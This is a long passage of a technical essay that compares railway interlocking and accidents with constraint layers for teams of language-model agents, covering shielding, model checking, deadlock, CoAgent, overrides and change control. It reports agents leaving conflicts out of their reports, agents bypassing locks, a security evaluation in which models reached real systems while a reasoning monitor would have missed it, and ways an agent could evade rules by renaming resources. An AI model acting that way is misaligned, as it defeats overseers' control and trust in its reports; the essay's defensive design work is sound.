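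*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to several learners. Its central shield checks the agents' chosen moves together and replaces an unsafe combination with a safe one, changing as few agents' moves as possible. If one robot stays put in a corridor and another is about to drive into it, the shield makes the second robot stay too. The computation needed to build this shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the paper also introduced sets of smaller shields, each covering the agents in one part of the environment, with agents passing from one shield to the next.

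Later researchers tried to do without central control while the agents run. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows the difficulty with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields have to ban 1. If 1 meant writing to a shared file, neither agent could ever write. A constraint layer avoids this by keeping a shared record of which agent holds the file.

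Adalat and colleagues use promises instead. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. Software checks the whole set of promises before the agents start, and each agent's shield then enforces that agent's promise. They tested this in six simulated environments, including a railway called Flatland. In three of the six, no set of separate shields without promises could satisfy the chosen safety rule. In the other three, agents with promises earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and approached the results of a central shield.

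These learners choose from a few known moves in a simulated world, so they are very different from an agent with a command line. They are more like a language model restricted to a fixed library of tools.

### An experiment with 48 coordination tasks

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model checking helps teams of language-model agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for 48 tasks from plain descriptions, each task involving three to seven agents. Each protocol set out the locks, the message channels and every agent's steps. A model checker then looked for deadlocks, locks held by two agents at once, and locks or messages left over at the end. Where an agent had a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the checker tried both options. If a check failed, Claude used the counterexample to repair the protocol.

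Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, but no check took more than a minute.

Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks with two smaller models under four arrangements, with zero, one or two injected faults and three repetitions, which made 3,456 runs. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement. Livelock means that agents keep acting without getting anywhere:

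| Arrangement | Met every objective | Deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a busy resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompts, with a monitor that rejects undeclared locks and messages | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Same prompts, without that monitoring | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

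The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so many runs stalled on their last few objectives.

Xia and colleagues measured the effect of model checking in a separate comparison. For 15 tasks, they ran both a protocol that had failed the check and one that had passed, under the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs with the failed protocol to 14.1% with the passing one, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The table does not isolate this effect because its first three arrangements all used checked protocols.

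Deadlocks remained because the proof assumed that agents would follow their steps in order, which was only an instruction in their prompts. The software enforced locks whatever the agents did. With the monitor or the mediator, there were no lock violations with either model, while the chat-room agents committed 879 violations with GPT-5 mini alone.

### Proofs for any number of agents

Checking rules with two or three agents does not show that they work for twenty. *Token Coherence* (2026) checks three agents sharing one document or other item, covering about 2,400 states, and explicitly leaves ten agents unverified. With n agents, the lease model has 3ⁿ × (n + 1) × 2 raw states, or about 1.3 million for ten agents and 146 billion for twenty.

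Induction avoids the count. Under the simple corrected rule, which grants the resource only when nobody holds it, the useful fact is:

If an agent is working, the layer's record names it as the holder.

The record can name only one agent, so two can never work together. The fact holds at the start, when nobody is working, and each kind of step preserves it:

- Requests and expiries change neither the holder nor who is working.
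- Before a grant, nobody holds the resource, so nobody is working. Afterwards, the only working agent is the new holder.
- An agent that finishes must have been the holder, so nobody else was working. Afterwards, nobody is working and nobody holds the resource.

The argument does not depend on the number of agents. It also reveals the original fault, because after the bad grant A is still working but the record names B.

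Some counting rules have equally short proofs. In Gu and Zhu's release system, each approval adds one unit to a store and each deployment uses one up:

unspent approvals = initial approvals + new approvals − deployments ≥ 0

The number of deployments can therefore never exceed the number of approvals. A simple "approved" flag would not guarantee this, because an agent could use it twice.

Engineers can also prove a cutoff, a size beyond which adding components cannot introduce a new kind of failure. They then need to check only systems up to that size. Cimatti and colleagues point out that cutoffs usually require a fixed arrangement of components with strong limits on its structure. A layer that treats all agents alike might meet those limits, but one with special rules for each agent probably would not.

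Khan has proved more than most about working software. Model checking with two agents produced an example of each of four timing errors, including stale reads. Khan then used a proof tool to prove 274 statements about the programs that detect or prevent these errors. The main weakness is the assumption that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Deployed models do not, and for them Khan claims only a weaker screening test. The lease model avoids this assumption because it does not describe the agents' outputs.

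### Checking protocols and policies

Researchers have also begun to check the rules by which agents communicate. *μACP* (2026) defines a protocol with only four kinds of message. A model checker confirmed that agents' resource counters never fall below zero and that messages to working agents eventually arrive, provided network delays do not stay unbounded forever. The model leaves out the messages' contents, so it cannot show whether they are true. In December 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge* described formal verification of MCP, a more complicated protocol, as still largely open.

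Live systems often use a lighter method than proving properties of all possible states. The software in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks each negotiation message against fixed rules as it arrives. This is fast enough for agents in use, but it can't show in advance that the rules are sufficient.

Some policies concern a series of actions that each look harmless on their own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and edits the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition. The monitor blocks the crossing by combining the aircraft's location, the earlier grant of medical status and the wording of the note. In simulations, monitoring all three aspects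 stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while monitoring only one or two let a substantial share through. The protection failed when an agent had a tool the monitor did not cover, or when somebody could forge the evidence.

### What a small, general layer can and cannot fix

**People still have to write the property to be proved.** Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning. If a mistranslated rule passes its proof, people may trust it more than they should. A small layer helps because people can write "no agent acts on a resource that another agent holds" once, review it carefully and apply it to every resource. They still have to write rules specific to one organisation, such as who may approve a refund, and they may forget one. Gu and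 Zhu give the example of a list of forbidden states that omits leaked passwords.

**The effects of a tool call may be unknown.** Keeping the layer small leaves less code to examine but does little about this problem, because each tool still needs a correct description. Gu and Zhu prove that safety on their model carries over to the real system only if the model tracks that system faithfully. If the software that interprets requests mistook a command to delete the live database for one that deletes a test copy, the layer would allow it, and every proof would still be valid. They consider this software the part most prone to error.

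**The list of agents and tools changes daily.** A general proof covers any number of agents, so adding agents doesn't require a new one. Adding tools doesn't either if their descriptions meet the proof's conditions, although a program can check only the form of a description and not whether it is true. Engineers have to recompute a computed supervisor when the workflow changes, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Computed supervisors are therefore better suited to a stable procedure such as releasing software than to a shared server where agents get new tools every day.

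## Waiting, deadlock and lost throughput

An interlocking that keeps every signal at red is safe, but no train can move. A correctly working interlocking can also end in a standstill after accepting a series of individually safe requests.

### Three trains at the passing station

Suppose an eastbound train, A, stands in T1 at the passing station. A second eastbound train, B, waits on line W, and a westbound train, C, waits on line E. T2 is free, and the interlocking will let either B or C into it.

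If the signaller lets C into T2 by route 4, everybody gets through. A leaves for the east by route 5, B enters T1 by route 1, C leaves for the west by route 8, and B then follows A. If the signaller instead lets B in by route 2, all three trains are stuck:

| Request | What it would do | Why the interlocking refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Route 3, E to T1 | Let C in | A is in T1 |
| Route 4, E to T2 | Let C in | B is in T2 |
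| Route 5, T1 to E | Let A out | C is on line E |
| Route 6, T2 to E | Let B out | C is on line E |

The interlocking is right to refuse all four routes, because each would send a train into track that another train occupies. If line W were empty, it would still accept route 7 or 8, each of which takes an eastbound train back the way it came. Recovery has to start with such a reversal. A backs onto line W, C enters T1, and B leaves for the east. Then A moves forward into T2, C leaves for the west, and A follows B. If a fourth train arrives on line W before A reverses, A cannot back out either.

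*Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction* (Luteberget, 2021) calls a railway "bound for deadlock" when no plan can get every train to its destination, even if some trains can still move. Two trains heading toward each other are already bound for deadlock, even when several stations apart, if they are too long to pass each other at any station between them.

### Who keeps the trains moving

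The timetable sets where trains will meet, and the signaller changes the plan when a train runs late. Software can do part of this work. Europe's Rail's *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting AnRS conceptual studies 1* (2025) describes automatic route setting, which combines the timetable with live reports from the track to choose each train's route. The interlocking still checks every request, so a bad choice by the signaller or the software delays trains but does not cause a collision.

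Deadlocks are rare. Dal Sasso, Lamorgese and colleagues (2022) write in *Easy Cases of Deadlock Detection in Train Scheduling* that most result from human error and involve two very long trains that have missed the last place where they could pass. They add that recovery is slow and expensive, and often requires new crew schedules and complicated switching moves. The problem is more pressing in the United States, where long freight trains dominate. Luteberget and Mannino (2026) report that the American railway Union Pacific runs deadlock detection inside its automatic dispatching tool.

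Luteberget's program warns of deadlock early by searching for any sequence of routes that gets every train to its destination. It ignores speed and braking, because they affect how long a plan takes but not whether one exists. It uses the trains' lengths, which determine how much track each one blocks. To shorten the search, the program makes trains take each route as soon as it becomes free, which removes plans that differ only in timing. On 20 test cases with up to 70 routes and seven trains, it took at most 0.19 seconds per case. An earlier method had taken over a minute on seven of those cases, though on a different computer.

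A simpler approach is to refuse any move that might lead to deadlock. Doshi, Tripathi and colleagues, in *Linear-Time Optimal Deadlock Detection for Efficient Scheduling in Multi-Track Railway Networks*, define a "safe" state by whether the trains can all finish, which has nothing to do with collisions:

SAFE(s) ⟺ every train has arrived in s ∨ some permitted move a gives SAFE(s + a)

Testing this exactly can take very long on a general network, so dispatching software often uses quick rules that also reject some safe states. For example, a rule that one platform track at the passing station must always stay empty would prevent the deadlock above, but it would also stop trains from passing each other there, which is the station's purpose. Doshi and colleagues show that an exact test is fast when every station and section has at least two tracks. On data from Indian Railways, scheduling programs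 produced shorter delays when they used the exact test.

Researchers have also formally checked software that avoids deadlock. *Ten Diverse Formal Models for a CBTC Automatic Train Supervision System* (Mazzanti and Ferrari, 2018) models eight metro trains on a layout with two rings of eight places each. If eight trains fill a ring, each waits for the one ahead and none can move. With seven, the train behind the empty place can always move. The software therefore counts the trains in each ring and holds back any train that would be the eighth. This is the same running total that protects a graphics card's memory, except that the limit is one below the real capacity.

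Nine model checkers confirmed the liveness property that all the trains eventually complete their journeys in every possible run. The model has 1,636,535 states, which was more than a tenth checker could handle. Raising the limit from seven to eight brings the deadlock back. The model covers one of three pieces of a larger metro layout, and no train in it breaks down.

### Deadlock among agents

*Kronecker Algebra-based Deadlock Analysis for Railway Systems* (Mittermayr, Blieberger and Schöbel, 2012) lists three ways to deal with deadlock in computing. Prevention makes deadlock impossible by rule, avoidance uses advance knowledge of what each process will need before granting anything, and detection waits until deadlock happens, then stops one process and restarts it later. Software can stop an agent and restart it somewhere else, which nobody can do with a train, but the agent loses its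 work so far.

The banker's algorithm is the best-known method of avoiding deadlock. Suppose agent B holds 30 GB of an 80 GB graphics card and will need 60 GB before it finishes. Agent C asks for 30 GB and will also need 60 GB. A check against the running total would allow C's request, because 30 + 30 is less than 80. But that would leave 20 GB free when each agent still needs another 30, so both could wait forever. The banker's algorithm refuses C for now, because granting the request would leave no agent certain to finish. The algorithm needs to know each agent's maximum in advance, which agents often cannot give.

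Preventing deadlock requires less of the agents. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on the dining philosophers, a classic deadlock puzzle. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same time, nobody can eat. When the agents all acted at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%.

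| What Gemini 2.5 Flash agents received | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| The ordinary instructions | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| A rule that odd and even seats start with opposite forks | 0% |

The seating rule needed no messages. A constraint layer could enforce a rule like this itself by accepting claims only in a fixed order. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides the outcome. That goes too far, because the models ranged from 25% to 90% under identical instructions, and the comparison in the table uses only one model. The benchmark also counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, although an agent could still put its fork down on the next turn.

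A follow-up study shows that a score can reward agents for doing nothing. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave each run one point for avoiding deadlock and up to half a point for meals, minus small penalties for uneven meals and idleness. Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827 even though its agents never ate. GPT-5.4's agents did eat, but it averaged 0.454 because 53% of its runs deadlocked.

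### Twenty agents doing the work of two or three

The company behind the coding tool Cursor met these problems while running hundreds of agents on one project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a first design in which equal agents claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Some agents held the lock too long, never released it, or failed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

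Simple arithmetic explains such a low ceiling. If each agent has to hold a single lock for a fraction f of its working time, any number of agents can together do the work of at most 1/f agents. Output equal to that of two or three agents suggests that each held Cursor's lock for between a third and a half of its working time, assuming nothing else slowed them down. If they had needed it for only 2% of the time, the ceiling would have been the work of fifty agents.

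Cursor next tried optimistic control, which was more robust, but the agents became cautious. They made small, safe changes and left the hard problems to others. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that more prompting did not fix the locking, and that agents rarely used a tool for waiting on another agent's work.

The final design separates planners from workers. A planner divides the project into tasks and assigns them, and it can create planners under it for particular areas. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, and reports to the planner that assigned the task. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. This account comes from one company, Cursor, and includes no controlled comparison. Cursor also changed models during the project.

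Several of the lock failures happened because the agents had to manage the lock themselves. A constraint layer that took and released claims itself would not skip either step, and it would reject changes from any agent that held no claim. Agents would still queue for the lock unless the layer split it into many smaller claims. Cursor's planners prevent most conflicting requests from arising, roughly as a timetable does for trains.

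Cursor also removed two checks that slowed everything down. One was an "integrator", a single role that checked quality and resolved conflicts for hundreds of workers, and the other was a rule that every commit had to be completely correct. Lin now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a clean-up before release. The integrator's failure is weak evidence against a constraint layer, because the integrator had to judge each piece of work, while a fixed rule can be applied without judgment. Tolerating errors makes sense for unreleased code, but on a live server an error may do damage before any clean-up.

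### CoAgent: an order, a notice and a repair

The most developed alternative to refusing is CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues published in June 2026. It lets agents act immediately and corrects the result afterwards. Four mechanisms make this work:

1. **A fixed order.** When the agents start, the software ranks them. The final result has to match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order.
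2. **Notices.** If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the software tells the later one what changed.
3. **Repair by the agent.** The notified agent decides whether the change affects its plan. If it does, the agent redoes only the steps that depended on the old information.
4. **Registered undo steps.** Before a tool changes anything, it saves what it would need to reverse the change. If two changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes the later-ranked one, applies the other and notifies the agent whose change it removed.

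The order is there to prevent a livelock in which agents correct each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 16. One agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each is notified of every change the other makes, x becomes 8, y becomes 4, x becomes 2, and so on. If the first agent ranks ahead of the second, only the second is notified. It sets y to 4 and stops. Running the two agents in turn gives the same result.

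Lyu and colleagues ran their ten colliding pairs of tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a Kubernetes cluster, ten times with each method. The third column gives the time for the agents that repaired a faulty release and prepared a canary from it:

| Method | Average speed, compared with one agent at a time | Time for the canary case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.0 | 50.2 s | Little |
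| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 63.7 s | 0.95 abandoned attempts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Two agents could at best double the speed, and because tasks differed in length, even uncoordinated pairs were only about 1.5 times as fast as agents run in turn. CoAgent therefore kept most of the available speedup. It used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn, compared with 1.83 times for optimistic control, which used tokens on work it abandoned and then again on redoing that work.

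In the canary case, locking deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The software cancelled the agent preparing the canary, and that agent sat idle for about 21 seconds before starting over from scratch. Under CoAgent, the same agent learned that the image had changed, checked it, and corrected the canary with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after the change.

The comparison puts locking at somewhat of a disadvantage. Agents took locks as they worked, first to read and then to write, which makes deadlock more likely. Lyu and colleagues did not test having agents take all their locks at once or in a fixed order, either of which would have prevented deadlock. Every trial also contained a conflict. If conflicts were rare, optimistic control would seldom have to discard any work.

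### Refusal or advice

The argument for advising agents instead of locking them out is that they think for a long time and read widely. A lock can therefore keep other agents waiting for minutes, often over a change that would not have affected their plans. An agent that is only advised of the change can recognize that nothing important is different and continue working.

The case for refusal rests on how models fail. Yang and colleagues argue that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is, and that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. But they also argue that neither locking nor optimistic control is better in general, and that database methods need to be redesigned for agents.

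Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent gives a correct final result under three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task correctly when alone. Every action must go through a registered tool that declares what it reads and changes. A notified agent must judge the notice correctly and repair exactly what it affects. The third assumption failed in five of 100 trials with DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model. At that rate, a system with ten such conflicts a week would produce a wrong result about every two weeks. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they did not test any on these ten workloads.

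Even with a better model, the proof would cover only the state after all the agents have finished. An interlocking has to prevent collisions at every moment, so proving that the trains end the day in the right places would not be enough. The faulty canary did no harm before its correction because it was not yet receiving traffic. If it had been, customers could have encountered the fault before it was corrected, and an undo step would not have changed that.

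Advice also works only if the agent has a reason to follow it. In the canary case, the notified agent needed the correct image to do its own job. An agent trying to take a port or graphics card that belongs to someone else gains nothing by holding back, and the agents in ClashBench usually interfered even after recognising the conflict. Telling them about a conflict they had already recognised would probably achieve little, so a constraint layer should block takeovers outright.

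Although CoAgent is described as "advisory", it does refuse some actions. It restricts agents to registered tools, and it refuses to let them send external email or make payments until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, because it treats these actions as impossible to undo. A slow agent can therefore delay an email for a long time, and if that agent hangs, the email may never go out. The layer would need a time limit on the wait, after which a person decides whether to stop the earlier agent or send the email anyway.

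## Overrides, alterations and false information

People will sometimes need a way round a system that can refuse requests. Railway Gazette commented in 2016 that every technical system must have an override for use when the system fails. Trains can still collide on an interlocked railway with a correct conflict table if someone uses an override, a technician has altered the wiring, or the interlocking has received false information about the track.

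### The substitute signal at Bad Aibling

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, on a single-track stretch of line in Bavaria, killing 12 people. The official report, Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), gives the time as 06:47. The line had modern signals and automatic train protection. The trains were scheduled to pass each other at Kolbermoor, but one was apparently running late.

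German signallers can switch on a substitute signal, an extra light that lets a driver pass a red signal when a fault keeps the main signal from clearing. Before this light came on, the interlocking did not check whether an opposing train had the line. According to Railway Gazette, one train probably passed two red signals under substitute signals. Train protection did not stop it because its driver had permission. Drivers must go slowly after a substitute signal, but that helped little because one train was travelling at close to 100 km/h.

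Prosecutors found no sign of a technical fault, according to DW's *Human error caused Bad Aibling train crash* (2016). The signaller noticed the mistake and made an emergency call, but it did not stop the trains. Bavaria's interior minister said the signaller had sent the wrong radio warning, according to The Local's *'String of mistakes' led to deadly Bavaria train crash*.

The accident broke the guarantee that opposing trains never have permission for the same track. The interlocking had kept the signals red, but the substitute signal bypassed all the interlocking's checks, including the one that was correctly protecting the other train. Afterward, people in Germany asked whether substitute signals should have their own protection. Railway Gazette worried that this would start a "vicious circle" of complexity and cost, since the new protection could also fail and need an override. This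 is a fair objection to repeating the whole interlocking, but a single check for an opposing train would be much simpler.

The risk remains. *Trouble due to operational error Bruchköbel station* (2025) investigates a near miss in February 2024 in which a German signaller again used the substitute signal.

### An occupied section reset to free at Altheim

A signaller can also override train detection. Many railways use axle counters, which count a train's axles into a section and out again. If a counter goes wrong, the section reads as occupied although it is empty, and the signaller can reset it to free. In May 2022 a signaller at Dieburg, near Frankfurt, reset a section that had a freight train in it. *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023), an investigation report published by the EU's railway agency, traces the accident back to a different system, which shows signallers the number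 of each train. Call the three freight trains A, B and C, in the order they were running:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:52 | The signaller at Babenhausen, the previous station, cancels a route for B. The train-number system wrongly moves B's number onto the line, where it overwrites A's |
| 02:53 | The signaller re-enters B's number at the station, and the system deletes it from the line. A now has no number |
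| 02:56 | The Babenhausen signaller deletes the blank entry that A has produced in the next section, which is Dieburg's responsibility |
| 03:11 | The Dieburg signaller sees an occupied section with no train number and assumes that the axle counter is faulty |
| 03:26 | B has orders to run through the section on sight. The Dieburg signaller clears the station's entry signal too early, and A, which was waiting there, comes in instead |
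| 03:34 | The signaller has watched the end of A go past, takes it for B, and resets the counter. B is still in the section |
| 04:04 | C enters the section on a proceed signal and hits B, killing C's driver |

B's driver could have prevented the collision. When the Dieburg signaller radioed to ask where B was, the driver repeatedly answered correctly. The signaller trusted the train-number display instead and tried to persuade the driver that B was somewhere else. The signaller had also noticed that the train passing the station was going too fast to be running on sight.

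A section should show as occupied until the train in it has left. The reset removed that guarantee and, as the investigators point out, turned a safe state into a potentially dangerous one. They also blame a recent change to the train-number system at Babenhausen. The system's managers do not seem to have noticed that it could now delete the number of a real train.

The report recommends correcting the train-number system, improving the way managers assess such changes, and making a mistaken reset harder. It mentions a "preparatory" reset, already used on other railways, which normally keeps a section blocked until the counter has correctly registered a train running through it. The investigators also want the signaller to have to wait for confirmation from someone else, such as the driver. Until better equipment is available, the first train after a reset could run on sight. Two trains could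 still end up in the same section, but a collision would do much less damage.

Errors of this kind are hard to train away because the assumption behind them is usually correct. If 49 out of 50 such readings were counter faults, a signaller who reset the counter every time would usually be right, but one reset in 50 would free a section with a train in it.

An override can also send a train into an occupied section. *Train collision Meinersen station* (2025) describes how a German signaller told a stopped freight train to continue in November 2022, although two other trains were in the section ahead. The signaller may have checked only the nearest part of the section, because the rest was displayed on another monitor. The investigators suggest checklists, or software that does not offer the next step until the signaller has finished the check.

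In June 2024 a goods train ran into the back of India's Kanchanjunga Express while the automatic signals were out of order. The Commission of Railway Safety (2026) found that staff had issued form T/A 912 when the rules required T/D 912. Railway zones had their own versions of the rules for these forms, and two months after the accident the national Railway Board replaced them with a single version.

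### Unapproved wiring at Clapham Junction and Waterloo

In November 1988 a technician rewiring the relay room at Clapham Junction in London disconnected an old wire at one end but did not cut it back or tie it out of the way. Two weeks later, more work in the same room pushed the loose end against its old terminal. Current then reached a relay that should have lost power whenever a train occupied the track. The next morning, 12 December, a signal showed proceed even though a train was standing beyond it. A second train ran into the back of the first, and 35 people died.

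The signal failure behind the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash was a wrong-side failure, caused by stray current that the circuit's fail-safe design could not detect. Anthony Hidden's official inquiry (1989) found that nobody had independently counted the wires, which would have revealed an extra one. The technician had taken one day off in 13 weeks. Hidden's 93 recommendations included independent testing and limits on working hours.

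In August 2017 a passenger train leaving London Waterloo ran over wrongly set points and hit a stationary engineering train at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2018) found that staff testing altered signalling had added temporary wiring to get round a problem. This wiring was not in any approved design, and it bypassed the check that the points were in position. The problem had arisen because the test equipment's design did not allow for later changes to the signalling. The investigators warned that the industry was forgetting some of the lessons of Clapham Junction.

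### False information at Balasore

On 2 June 2023 the Coromandel Express was approaching Bahanaga Bazar station, in India's Balasore district, at 128 km/h. The signals showed green for the main line, but the points led to a loop line where a loaded iron ore train was standing. The express hit it, and derailed coaches struck the end of another passenger train on the next track. The Ministry of Railways' *Inquiry Report on Balasore Train Accident* (2023) gives the death toll as 295.

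According to the Commission of Railway Safety (2026), the official inquiry blamed two pieces of work on the signalling circuits: an earlier alteration in an equipment hut at the north end of the station and the replacement of an electric barrier at a level crossing. Together they caused what the full report, quoted by Frontline, calls a "false feed" into the interlocking's circuit for these points. The interlocking therefore cleared the signal for the main line while the points still lay towards the loop. Its rule that points must be in position before a signal clears did not prevent this, because the information about their position was false.

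Several earlier checks could have caught the fault. Frontline reports that the staff were working from a wiring diagram for a different level crossing, which did not fit the site, and that supervisors had to decide on the changes themselves. The points had repeatedly behaved oddly, but the station master had not told the signalling staff. In May 2022, wrong wiring and a cable fault in the same railway division had sent a train along a different route from the one its signals showed. The inquiry concluded that proper corrective action after that incident would have prevented the collision.

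The Commission made 14 recommendations, many of them about altering circuits. It said staff should test the circuits against the drawings before changing anything, work only from an approved diagram, and have a separate team test the result. The railways issued new rules on alterations within weeks. But when they replied to the recommendation for a separate team, the only check they mentioned for minor work was a final test with the assistant station master.

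The Commission also recommended that an electronic interlocking treat contradictory information about the position of points as a fault and shut down. One relay indicates that the points are in their normal position and another that they are reversed, so the two should never be active together. Such a check would probably have stopped the express, provided the relay for the true position was still working. Indian Railways revised its standard circuit in August 2024. It rejected a related proposal to block certain commands to the points because a committee found that blocking them caused other problems.

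*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as correct logic acting on "untrustworthy inputs". Model checking assumes its inputs are accurate, so it would not have found the fault at Balasore.

### An AI test that was connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar failure in AI testing, in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests. Each model's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that had built the tests. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs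 during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The models found plenty of evidence that the internet was real, but misread it in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for its secure connections, and took this as a sign of a simulation. It also decided that the date, 2026, proved that the environment was staged.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing its surroundings and concluded that it was on a complete copy of the internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped.
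- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, after a fuller investigation that also covered a fourth incident, it put more of the blame on biased reasoning. It had shown individual tool results from the Mythos 5 run to separate copies of the same model, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs that the system was real. The model in the original run had started from a false premise and fitted later evidence to it, as the signaller at Dieburg had.

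The misconfiguration and the misreading need separate remedies. Isolating the test is the more dependable one, because it would have prevented the harm with or without the misreading. Monitoring is less dependable if it relies on the model's own account. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

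### Letting one action through

A constraint layer for agents also needs an override. Suppose an agent that was making a backup has crashed, leaving 40 GB of temporary files. Its claim on the disk still stands, and another agent needs the space. The layer refuses to delete the files, and somebody has to decide whether to allow it. The accidents suggest this procedure:

1. The layer shows the person what it is protecting and why it refused. The agent's explanation comes second, since agents in ClashBench often left the conflict out of their reports.
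2. The person gets evidence from a source other than the layer's record. Here, the operating system can report whether the backup program is still running.
3. The override lets one agent take one action on one resource, and expires after a few minutes. LeaseGuard's override also works only once.
4. The override suspends only the check that is causing the problem. The layer still refuses if another agent is reading the files or if they include the only remaining backup.
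5. The agent acts in the most cautious way available, much as a train runs on sight after a reset. It could move the files to a holding folder and delete them a day later.
6. The layer logs the override, and somebody reviews it.

The fourth step matters most, because it is the protection that was missing at Bad Aibling. It requires the layer's checks to be separate enough that a person can suspend one while the rest keep working. An "administrator mode" that turns off every check is easier to build, but it has the same fault as the substitute signal.

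A second approver adds little if both people are looking at the same wrong display. The driver at Altheim, who knew where the train was, would have been a better check than another signaller. People also need a quick way to cancel an override they regret, and should practise using it.

The log is useful even if nothing goes wrong. Railway Gazette writes that the safest railways pay close attention to "precursor incidents", mistakes that could have caused an accident but did not. If people keep overriding the same rule, either the rule is wrong or they have stopped checking before they approve.

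### Changing the rules

Somebody will have to change a constraint layer whenever agents get new tools or resources. Each change needs a fixed procedure:

1. Compare the rules, tool descriptions and permissions now in use with the recorded version. If they differ, find out why before changing anything.
2. Write down the exact change and get approval from somebody who did not write it.
3. Stop granting claims on the affected resources, and wait for existing claims to end.
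4. Make only the approved change. If it does not fit, return to step 2 instead of improvising.
5. Have a separate person or program test the result.
6. Remove anything temporary, compare the system with the record again, and reopen it.

Step 3 is there because an agent may be relying on a claim it received under the old rules. If the new rules allow something the old claim excluded, another agent could interfere with work still in progress.

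The tests in step 5 must include requests that the layer should refuse. A test that only checked that permitted trains could run would have passed at Clapham Junction, where the fault was a signal that cleared too easily. For the four agents that share a database, a disk and a graphics card, the tester should try each of the three conflicting pairs in both orders. The tester should also make all three claims on the graphics card, which together exceed its memory, and check that the layer refuses the last one.

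This procedure takes time, and people will be tempted to skip it for small changes, but the wiring at Waterloo was a small, temporary change. Automated tests can make the procedure quick enough to use every time, with a person approving only the change.

Anthropic's experience suggests how many faults can build up without such control. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its model training environments for about a month, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including misconfigurations, and required each corrected environment to pass a new review before use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the company is also making warnings harder to dismiss.

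**No agent should be able to change its own limits.** It may suggest a new rule but should not have write access to the rules or to the information they depend on, such as tool descriptions, the list of resource names, health tests and logs. An agent that can rename a resource or mark another agent's job as dead could get around the rules without changing them. At Altheim, the signaller at Babenhausen could delete an entry that belonged to Dieburg, and the investigators said the railway must withdraw that access.

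### Comparing the record with reality

Even with good change control, the layer's record will sometimes be wrong. Software should therefore keep testing it against the actual system:

| What the record states | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The test environment has no internet access | Try to connect from inside; every attempt should fail |
| Claims on the disk add up to 90 GB | Measure how much space the agents' files take up |
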